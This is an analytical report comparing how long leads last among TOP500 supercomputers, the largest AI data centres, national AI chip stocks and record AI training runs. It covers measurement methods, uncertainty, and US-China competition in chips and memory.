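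The slowdown had begun earlier among smaller machines. Strohmaier and colleagues found that the speed of the 500th machine grew 1.91-fold a year until 2008 and 1.55-fold a year afterwards. They also found that, in machines without accelerators, speed per processor kept growing steadily at 1.45-fold a year. Growth in the number of processors per machine fell from 1.29-fold a year to 1.07-fold after 2008, which means buyers mostly stopped ordering ever larger machines.

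Electricity is probably a large part of the reason. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, notes that once a machine uses all the power its building can supply, the owner has to build a bigger one, wait for more efficient hardware or rent capacity elsewhere. The Earth Simulator drew 3.2 megawatts, and LineShine draws 42. The Next Platform (2019) reports that Strohmaier has blamed the end of Dennard scaling, under which smaller transistors needed proportionally less power, so each generation of chips could do much more work on the same supply.

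Owners now keep their machines longer. The average time a system spends on the list tripled between 2008 and 2017, according to Feldman. Until 2012, about 190 of the 500 machines on each list were new. Only 27 were new on the November 2026 list, the lowest number TOP500 has recorded.

The next table splits the record at June 2013, when Tianhe-2 took the lead. Each tenure belongs to the period in which it began.

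| | June 1993 to Nov 2012 | June 2013 to Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 40 | 28 |
| Annual growth of the fastest machine | 1.9× | 1.4× |
| Median lead ratio | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Time-equivalent of that ratio | 10 months | 23 months |
| Completed tenures | 16 | 6 |
| Median completed tenure | 9 months | 2 years |

Lead ratios have barely changed, but a typical lead now corresponds to more than twice as much time as before. All six completed tenures in first place since 2013 lasted at least three lists, whereas half of the earlier ones lasted only one.

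In both periods the time-equivalent lead is very close to the median tenure. This is largely a matter of arithmetic, because the growth rate of the fastest machine is roughly the jump in speed at each change of leader divided by the time between changes. Slow growth at the top and infrequent changes of leader are therefore nearly the same fact. The processor counts are better evidence of a real change, since they come from the whole list and don't depend on which machine was first.

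The overall typical tenure of a year and a half therefore combines periods of fast and slow growth. The fast-growing period is the better comparison for AI. At the 3.3-fold annual growth of the largest AI data centres, even a 1.9-fold lead would equal less than seven months of growth.

### What made some leads last

Leaders that entered with a larger lead tended to stay in first place longer, though not reliably. The nine that entered with more than twice the runner-up's speed had a median tenure of four lists, compared with one list for the other thirteen. The rank correlation between the speed ratio on entry and tenure is 0.40, and with only 22 cases, a correlation that strong would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

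Larger initial leads did not always last longer. The K computer was 3.2 times as fast as its nearest rival when it took first place but stayed there for only a year, while BlueGene/L was just 1.4 times as fast and stayed there for three and a half years.

BlueGene/L kept first place for so long because it was upgraded, from 70.7 teraflop/s at the start to 478.2 at the end. Within seven months, a smaller machine of the same design at an IBM research centre had passed its original speed, reaching 91.3 teraflop/s on TOP500's June 2005 list.

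ASCI Red's time in first place was similar. In November 1998 it ran at 1,338 gigaflop/s, and TOP500 listed the second-fastest machine at 891. By June 1999 a new American machine, ASCI Blue Mountain, had reached 1,608, which would have taken first place if the owners of ASCI Red had not raised its speed to 2,121 gigaflop/s (TOP500, 1999). The number of processors rose by only 3% while the theoretical peak rose by 72%, so nearly all of the gain came from faster processors. A further upgrade kept ASCI Red narrowly ahead of ASCI Blue-Pacific, at 2,379 against 2,144 gigaflop/s, until ASCI White arrived in November 2000.

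Other machines took a median of two lists, or one year, to match a leader's entry speed, and a mean of about fifteen months. These figures leave out the effect of upgrades. A leader that stopped building would therefore typically have lost its advantage six months sooner than the record of first places suggests.

Governments provided most of the money for upgrades and new machines. ASCI Red was the first product of the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, a Department of Energy programme for defence work. TOP500 credits the programme with opening up "a completely new source of funds". The programme also paid for ASCI White, and together the two machines kept the United States in first place for five years. A Chinese military university developed Tianhe-2, partly for government security applications. No private company has owned a first-place machine, although companies built many of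 them.

Some leads lasted partly because state programmes are slow. Japan began planning CP-PACS in 1991, and the machine took first place in November 1996. The United States announced Summit and its sister machine Sierra in November 2014, intending to beat Tianhe-2, and Summit took first place in June 2018. A government that starts planning only after losing the lead may need three or four years to regain it. Quick reversals happened mostly because the rival had already ordered its machine when the new leader appeared.

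In April 2015 the US government stopped Intel from supplying chips to Chinese supercomputing centres, which blocked a planned upgrade of Tianhe-2. Fourteen months later, Tianhe-2 lost first place to another Chinese machine, TaihuLight, which used Chinese processors and was 2.7 times as fast. By the time Summit was ready, it had to beat TaihuLight rather than Tianhe-2. The embargo may have slowed Tianhe-2's owners, but China kept first place for three years after it began. LineShine, like TaihuLight, runs on Chinese-designed chips.

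### Why the list is a weak guide to AI

Linpack requires 64-bit arithmetic, which stores each number to about sixteen significant digits. Chips designed for AI devote much of their area to 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic instead. LineShine has no such chips and uses only general-purpose processors, without graphics chips or other accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*.

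In the HPL-MxP benchmark, a machine does most of the calculation in low precision and then corrects the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit one. LineShine came only fourth on this benchmark in TOP500's June 2026 results, behind El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier. It was practically level with JUPITER, a German machine less than half as fast on Linpack. El Capitan was 9.6 times as fast in mixed precision as on Linpack, while LineShine was only 3.6 times as fast. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) attributes this difference to LineShine's design.

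The contrast is even sharper with CHIE-4, a machine built for AI. SoftBank, a Japanese company, owns the machine, which uses Nvidia's B200 chips and is 21st on the main list. LineShine is 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 on Linpack but only 2.4 times as fast on the mixed-precision test. That test is only a rough proxy for AI, since it still solves linear equations and ends with a 64-bit answer.

Most large AI machines are not on the Top500 list. Microsoft's Eagle, which entered in 2023, has 14,400 H100 chips and still ranked seventh in November 2026. The largest AI data centres, such as xAI's Colossus, have many times as many chips and have never entered. The slowdown since 2013 doesn't apply to them. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* reports that growth in listed capacity is slowing while growth in the capacity of AI training systems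 is speeding up.

China's absence distorts even the record of traditional supercomputers. It had 228 machines on the TOP500 list in November 2019 and has 18 now. TOP500 reported in June 2025 that China had added none for the second list in a row. LineShine's appearance looks like a deliberate exception, and experts quoted in The Express Tribune took it as evidence that China can build such machines without foreign chips. LineShine was installed in 2025, so El Capitan may have lost its lead some months before the list showed it.

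At least one earlier leader, Fugaku, was probably not the fastest machine in the world for its whole time in first place. The Chinese supercomputer OceanLight, completed in March 2021, could reach about one exaflop/s, more than twice Fugaku's speed. Its owners entered it for the Gordon Bell Prize, which it won, but never submitted it to the TOP500. Counting OceanLight would cut Fugaku's time in first place from two years to about nine months, and Frontier's lead on entry from 2.5-fold to almost nothing.

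The corrected record would still show longer leads than before 2013. Ranking OceanLight first, at one exaflop/s, on both 2021 lists lowers the median lead ratio since 2013 from 1.9 to about 1.7 and leaves the median tenure at two years.

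## AI data centres and chip stocks: leads by site, company and country

First place among AI data centres changes much more often than first place on the TOP500. The record for the largest site has passed to a new holder eight times since August 2024, and the typical holder kept it for about two months. That figure is rough because owners publish no benchmark results for these sites, so outsiders have to estimate their size from satellite photographs and paperwork. Every record-holder has been in the United States. China, in second place, is more than two years behind in the total number of chips its companies own.

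### Measuring a data centre from the outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group estimates a site's size. Its researchers find candidates in news reports, company announcements and permits, then check satellite images for rows of cooling fans, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Buildings generally count as one site if they share a chip owner or operator and stand within about 10 km of each other, even if no network connects them.

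The estimate is based on cooling equipment, which limits how much hardware can run because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They then subtract the heat from lighting and power supplies to get the IT power, which is the electricity available to the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in the building's permit.

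Epoch AI then estimates the number of chips by dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power for servers and networking, and converts the result into H100-equivalents. If the owner has not disclosed which chips the site uses, Epoch AI assumes they are the models the company was buying about three months earlier.

Colossus 2 in Memphis is easier to measure because its owner, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX), disclosed its chips in a stock-market filing. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the first cluster had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors drawing 210 megawatts. Other computing equipment adds 14%, bringing IT power to 239 megawatts. Each processor is as fast as about 2.5 H100s, so the cluster is equivalent to 278,000 H100s. At the same ratios, a site with the same chips and 500 megawatts of IT power would be equivalent to about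 580,000 H100s.

Misidentifying the chips can therefore distort an estimate of a site's compute as much as miscounting the fans. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, uses the company's own Trainium2 chips and has 818,000 H100-equivalents of compute on 1,037 megawatts. With GB200s, the same power would support about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. New Carlisle was the world's largest site by power in early November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, although Colossus 2 had more compute.

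Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, but some errors have been larger. Its researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch's method of estimating power from cooling equipment does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. New Carlisle, which has held the record more often than any other site, has these buildings.

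Epoch AI's coverage of the world's AI compute has grown quickly. The 13 sites it first tracked had about 15% of the total, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026, it put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

### Record-holders since August 2024

The table follows Epoch AI's series of record-holders, which ends in June 2026. For Colossus 2, it uses the date and size Epoch AI published in August, after the site had expanded.

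| Largest site | Owner | First place from | Days in first place | H100-equivalents on entry | Multiple of previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papillion | Google | 11 Aug 2024 | 22 | 80,000 | – |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 2 Sept 2024 | 294 | 100,000 | 1.25 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 23 June 2025 | 113 | 300,000 | 1.50 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 14 Oct 2025 | 70 | 370,000 | 1.23 |
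| New Carlisle | Amazon | 23 Dec 2025 | 66 | 470,000 | 1.27 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 27 Feb 2026 | 24 | 490,000 | 1.04 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 23 Mar 2026 | 66 | 690,000 | 1.41 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 28 May 2026 | 18 | 760,000 | 1.10 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 15 June 2026 | over 5 months so far | 1,112,000 | 1.46 |

The median completed tenure is 66 days. Papillion led for at least 22 days. Its tenure may have begun before the series starts in August 2024, but counting that time would raise the median to 68 days at most. Colossus 1 led for 294 days, more than twice as long as any other site so far except Colossus 2, which still leads. The leader on a random date held the record for about 170 days on average, because Colossus 1's tenure was so long.

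Colossus 1 led for so long partly because it doubled in size in February 2025. A Microsoft site that Epoch AI lists as Project Osmium passed Colossus 1's original capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents after about six months, and New Carlisle passed the enlarged capacity of 200,000 after four. As with BlueGene/L on the TOP500, rivals caught up with each version of the leader well before they took first place.

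### Many of the changes are within the margin of error

Five of the eight new leaders passed the old record by less than a factor of 1.3, and six of the eight completed tenures lasted less than three months. Epoch AI expects its estimates for record-holders to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true size and within three months of the true date 80% of the time. If errors in size are independent and log-normal, the two sites are expected to be in the wrong order at nearly two of the eight changes. Prometheus first took the lead by an estimated 4%, so the probability that it was actually ahead was only slightly above 50%.

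However, Epoch AI's errors for any one site are probably in the same direction, since misjudging the chips there would likely skew every estimate for that site. On the published figures, New Carlisle led for 245 days in three separate spells. An error of a factor of 1.3 in either direction is within the stated margin. If the site's true size was 1.3 times the estimate throughout, it led continuously from June 2025 to June 2026, or 357 days. If the estimates were 1.3 times too high, it led for only about 70 days.

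Other accounts of New Carlisle also disagree with these dates. According to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), construction began in September 2024 and Amazon had seven buildings running there within seven months, that is, by April 2025, but Epoch AI has no chips running there on 10 May. In September 2025, three months after New Carlisle took first place in Epoch AI's series, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, still called Colossus 1 the largest fully operational single cluster, excluding Google.

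That disagreement is partly about definitions. A cluster is a group of chips that can work together on one job, and it can be smaller or larger than a site. Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, spans three states (Albergotti, 2025, *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*).

The median of 66 days is probably too short, because random errors add false changes of leader. But on Epoch AI's dates, no site has yet led for a full year, even if New Carlisle led throughout its strongest period.

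### The current lead

Epoch AI estimates that in late November 2026 Colossus 2 had 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 1,019,000, a lead ratio of 1.45. At 3.3-fold annual growth, this is a lead of just under four months. Across the range of growth rates in Epoch AI's simulations, the lead is between three and five months. Under the same assumptions about error as before, there is about a 10% chance that Abilene is the larger site.

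Epoch AI raised its estimate for Abilene, the runner-up, from 509,000 to 764,000 on 28 October (*AI data centers updates*), and the figure had reached 1,019,000 within about a month. On mid-October estimates, New Carlisle would have ranked second.

Construction schedules suggest a much longer lead than four months. In June, Epoch AI projected that no site would have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Goodnight, a site for Google DeepMind, would be the first to pass it, with about 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027. On that schedule, Colossus 2 would lead for more than fifteen months in total, with ten months remaining.

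The two estimates differ because the formula assumes that the runner-up will keep growing at the normal rate. Abilene already has all the power its current plans call for. Colossus 2 is still growing, and in August Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.82 million H100-equivalents in early 2027. New Carlisle's plans end at about 1.75 million in early 2028, which would be too few to overtake it. Known building projects are therefore a better guide than the formula, just as American supercomputer orders were during Fugaku's lead.

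Delays are more likely than early completions, and a challenger's delay keeps the leader ahead for longer. In June Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach a million H100-equivalents by October, but in late November Prometheus had 770,000. The site that eventually takes the lead may be much larger than the one it overtakes. A site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, is due to reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, nearly twice the planned size of Colossus 2.

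### Leads between owners and between users

Even the largest site has only a small part of the world's AI compute. New Carlisle, the largest on 31 March 2026, had about 690,000 H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20.2 million by the end of 2025, roughly the number that could have been running by then, so New Carlisle had 3.4% of the total. Google owned about 25% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

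Ranking owners by their largest site leaves the tenures in the table unchanged, because first place went to a different owner each time. Ranking them by their total stock of chips puts Google first instead, with about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with just under 3.5 million for Microsoft. Epoch AI attributes this lead to the company's own TPU chips, which provided almost 4 million of Google's total.

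The order changes again among the developers that use the chips. OpenAI was first in December 2025, with an uncertain 10% lead over Google DeepMind. Epoch AI puts Anthropic third with 1.19 million H100-equivalents, Meta's AI lab fourth with about 1 million and SpaceXAI fifth with 615,000.

| Comparison | Date | First | Second | Lead ratio | Annual growth | Time-equivalent lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
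| Largest site | Late Nov 2026 | Colossus 2 | Abilene | 1.45 | 3.3× | Just under 4 months |
| Chips owned | End of 2025 | Google | Microsoft | About 1.4 | 3× | About 4 months |
| Chips used by a developer | Dec 2025 | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | 1.10 | 4× | Less than 1 month |

The growth rates for owners and users come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which reports that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 while OpenAI's quadrupled. At OpenAI's growth rate, Anthropic was about three months behind OpenAI in December 2025, and SpaceXAI was about nine months behind. All five developers were within a year of one another.

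SpaceXAI owns the world's largest site but came last of the five in compute used. It rents much of its capacity to a competitor, Anthropic. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all of Colossus 1, about 276,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. It also uses part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equals nearly a quarter of all the compute Anthropic had five months earlier. Anthropic probably began using it within weeks of signing, far sooner than it could have built its own site.

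The "user" column in Epoch AI's list of record-holders shows who uses each site now. Because of this deal, it lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 from September 2024, when xAI was using it. Reading the column as a record of past users would give Anthropic an unbroken lead of 407 days across Colossus 1 and New Carlisle, instead of the 113 days it had at New Carlisle.

It is also unclear which developer has the most compute at a single site today. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor share Colossus 2, while Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the only user of Abilene. OpenAI has the most unless one of the other three has more than about 70% of Colossus 2.

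OpenAI's lead over Anthropic may already be gone. Some outside forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from 1.9 for OpenAI and an estimated 1.4 for Anthropic a year earlier. Both are growing faster than the industry, which is possible because they began with only 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies with a combined 20% that quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples, would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, either could grow faster than the industry only by taking chips from the other, and leads between developers would depend more directly on who can pay the most.

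### How American rivals catch up

American companies mostly catch up by finishing projects they started long before they fell behind. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while the median lead has lasted about two months. If a company began building only when it lost first place, the leader would change several times before its site was ready.

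Some builders are much faster than others. xAI built Colossus 1 inside an old Electrolux factory in 122 days. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that Colossus 2 took six months to reach 200 megawatts, compared with about 15 months for clusters by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. Epoch AI's record shows a slightly slower build. Workers began clearing land in February 2025 and had installed 200 megawatts of cooling by September, but the first cluster didn't start running until October. The site passed a million H100-equivalents in June 2026, less than sixteen months after work began.

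Most of these companies also buy chips from Nvidia, whose four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for its chip ownership estimates. When a new Nvidia chip comes out, all of them can order it, so none can stay ahead for long just by having better chips. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, which gives them a second source.

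Shared suppliers can also favour the leader when supplies are short. The scarce inputs for AI chips in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If total chip output is fixed for a year, every extra chip one company gets leaves one fewer for its rivals. A company with enough money could try to buy up the supply in advance, but the leads measured so far give little sign that any company has succeeded.

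Catching up may take longer as projects grow. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, building a very large one or its power plant takes two to three, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Overall, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. The record for a single site grows tenfold roughly every two years, so leads could lengthen noticeably by 2030. However, Colossus 2 is evidence against this, since it reached the size of a very large data centre in well under two years.

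### The lead of the United States over China

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American owners. The five biggest American companies had 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They had about fourteen times as much compute as the Chinese companies, which would be a lead of about 2.4 years if both sides' stocks tripled every year. China's share has been falling, so on recent trends it is not catching up. No third country is close, and Pilz and colleagues describe the role of Britain, Germany and Japan in AI supercomputers as marginal.

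These figures leave out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. That would add substantially to China's stock of about a million H100-equivalents, but China would need millions more chips to come near the American total.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a useful test of what China can do with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents since August 2026, all from Huawei's Ascend processors. On 6 November Epoch AI reported that this was 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. By the end of the month the share had fallen to 5.5% because Colossus 2 had grown.

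Horinger is about two years behind the largest American site, which had passed 81,000 H100-equivalents by September 2024. Horinger should reach 141,000 in February 2028, when it would be three years behind Colossus 1, which passed that level in February 2025.

Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's June series puts it at about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, less than a year after an American site passed that size. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Alibaba was still relying mainly on Nvidia chips in mid-2025. Access to foreign chips is probably one reason Zhangbei was so much closer to the American sites than Horinger was. If Zhangbei hasn't grown since January, Colossus 2 is now eleven times as large, and the lag has grown to about two years.

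### Why this lead is harder to close

An American company that falls behind can order the same chips as the leader or rent a rival's data centre. US export controls largely stop Chinese companies from ordering the leader's chips, so China must either obtain foreign chips under restrictions or make its own. The controls also cover the machines and memory needed to make advanced chips. China built LineShine, the fastest supercomputer on the Linpack benchmark, with domestic processors, but AI requires far larger numbers of more specialised chips.

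Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei would produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, about 26 times as much. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone exceeds all the AI compute that the world's chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

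Memory is the most immediate obstacle. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it working. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before American restrictions took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half will use slower memory.

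Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly as many as it will make this year with memory from all sources. Nvidia's output could rise to nearly 100 million over the same two years. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its 2028 output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

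By then, the speed of Huawei's chips will also limit how much compute it can produce. In 2026, Nvidia will have about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and Nvidia's chips provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte. Nvidia could therefore produce nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei from those supplies. In 2028, the memory gap should shrink to 11-fold, but the gap in compute per gigabyte should grow to ninefold, leaving a total gap of about 100-fold.

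The difference in speed comes largely from manufacturing. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. It fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors. Huawei plans to compensate by putting more silicon in each package, and its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should roughly match the Nvidia B200 of late 2024. That would keep Huawei four years behind. Huawei also plans to stack layers of processor circuits, but the first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to do the same.

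Even these comparisons may overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, because they use peak speeds. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

### How the gap could narrow

American policy could narrow the gap faster than Chinese industry can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States let Nvidia sell China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the shipment would be about three times the total computing power Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Counting only new chips from Nvidia and Huawei, China's share of world compute would rise from about 5% to 11% within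 a year with the sales, and fall to about 4% without them.

Chinese memory production could also grow quickly after 2028. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China increases its high-bandwidth memory production 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, which lets Huawei produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. This would still be only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output for 2028, but that is up from 1%. The gap would narrow further if American compute grew more slowly. That might happen, because companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and cannot increase that by 70% every year for long unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

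Measuring compute in H100-equivalents also exaggerates China's disadvantage for some kinds of work. How fast a trained model runs often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory than on how fast it calculates. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese-made memory would be 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028, about three times its share by calculating speed. Huawei's Ascend 950DT may equal Nvidia's B300 in bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also connects more chips into one system, up to 8,192 in the system due at the end of 2026, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. It is uncertain how well such a system works in practice, because Huawei hasn't published the figures for communication between distant chips.

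Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has gone much further, saying of China, "We're very, very close." Blablová and Rahman provided some support for this in 2025, when they found that the best Chinese chip was a third as fast as the best Western one in 16-bit arithmetic, up from about a tenth in 2018. But Nvidia's lead is now nearly sevenfold in the 4-bit arithmetic that the newest chips offer, and Epoch AI expects it to be about 17.5-fold in 2027. Huang also had a commercial interest in the claim, since he was lobbying the American government to let Nvidia sell more chips to China.

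Electricity is the strongest reason to think that the order could eventually reverse. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China ahead in energy but consider the United States and its allies dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. China needs the energy advantage because Horinger gets only 40% as much compute from each megawatt as Colossus 2 does. In the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one contributor gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, because by then China might have mastered the most advanced lithography and American companies could be running short of power. Until China has the machines for that lithography, more electricity can run more Huawei chips but cannot make up for the shortage of them.

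## The largest AI training runs: leads in training compute

A record-setting training run has typically been about three times as large as any earlier run by another developer, and has held the record for roughly a year before another developer exceeded it. These leads last much longer than leads between data centres, which have typically lasted about two months. They are also much less certain, because most leading developers no longer disclose their training compute. A developer can hold this record without having the most chips, as xAI did from February 2025 until about April 2026.

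### Estimating the size of a run

Some developers publish their training compute. For the rest, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data. The count depends on the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) and the number of tokens (word fragments) processed in training. For each parameter and token, training takes about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations.

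Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's figure.

The other main method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, each with a peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. In its table *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation and arrives at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

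Counting operations gives a lower figure for the same model. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two methods would agree if the chips had run at 22% of their peak. Estimates of training compute can therefore differ by a factor of 1.4 even when the developer discloses a lot.

### How rough the figures are for closed models

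OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI disclose much less about their best models. Epoch AI sorts its estimates of training compute into three confidence levels in *AI models*. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 30. The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, are speculative. The 90% interval for GPT-4's training compute is 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

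Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok 3, xAI's February 2025 model, is labeled "confident", although it depends partly on xAI's own comparisons. xAI said Grok 3 took around 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, and that Grok 2 took more than GPT-4. Epoch AI combined these statements with the training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

For some models, Epoch AI has to estimate training compute from test scores. It uses models whose compute is known to fit a curve of scores against compute for each test, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times its actual compute.

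This method is particularly unsuitable for measuring leads because it assumes the relationship between compute and scores that needs testing. A developer with unusually good algorithms gets high scores from little compute, so the method will overestimate how much it used. Epoch AI limits this problem by fitting the curves only to fairly efficient models, but cannot remove it.

Errors this large can easily put two runs in the wrong order. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4, but if the errors in the two estimates are independent and log-normal, there is about a one-in-three chance that GPT-4 used more.

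### The record since GPT-3

The table lists the language models that set a record for training compute. The figures up to Grok 3 come from Epoch AI's data, except GPT-3's, which is rounded and comes from *Compute & Hardware*. Google and DeepMind count as one developer throughout.

| Model | Developer | Release | FLOP | Ratio to largest earlier run by another developer | Months until another developer exceeded it |
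|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | – | 15 (FLAN 137B) |
| FLAN 137B | Google | Sept 2021 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 (GPT-3) | 15 (GPT-3.5) |
| PaLM | Google | Apr 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 (EXAONE 1.0) | 8 (GPT-3.5) |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 (Minerva) | 9 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 14 (Grok 3) |
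| Grok 3 | xAI | Feb 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.3 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 14 (GPT-5.5) |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 (Claude Opus 4) | 9 (GPT-5.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Apr 2026 | About 10²⁷ | 2 (Grok 4) | Not known |

The median ratio is 3.3 (range 1.5 to 9.3). The median time until another developer exceeded the record is 14 months (range 8 to 15).

Google's mathematics model Minerva has no row of its own because 92% of its compute came from PaLM's original training. Minerva's total was slightly larger than GPT-3.5's, so GPT-3.5 passed PaLM without setting a record. Several training runs in mid-2021 used about as much compute as GPT-3's, and one of them may have surpassed GPT-3's a few weeks before FLAN did.

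FLAN's figure is doubtful. Epoch AI's estimate assumes that the underlying model, LaMDA, was trained on 2.49 trillion tokens, which would take more compute than the roughly 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP reported in Google's LaMDA paper. Without FLAN, two other models would have held the record: Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, and EXAONE 1.0, from the South Korean company LG. Neither would have held it for more than four months. The median ratio would then be 2.8, and the median time nine months.

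A table covering every kind of AI would start with a much longer lead. According to Epoch AI's data, training AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in October 2017, took about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3. No model from outside DeepMind's parent company clearly exceeded that until Megatron-Turing, four years later. This was probably more because few companies then saw a reason to spend so much on one model than because they couldn't afford to.

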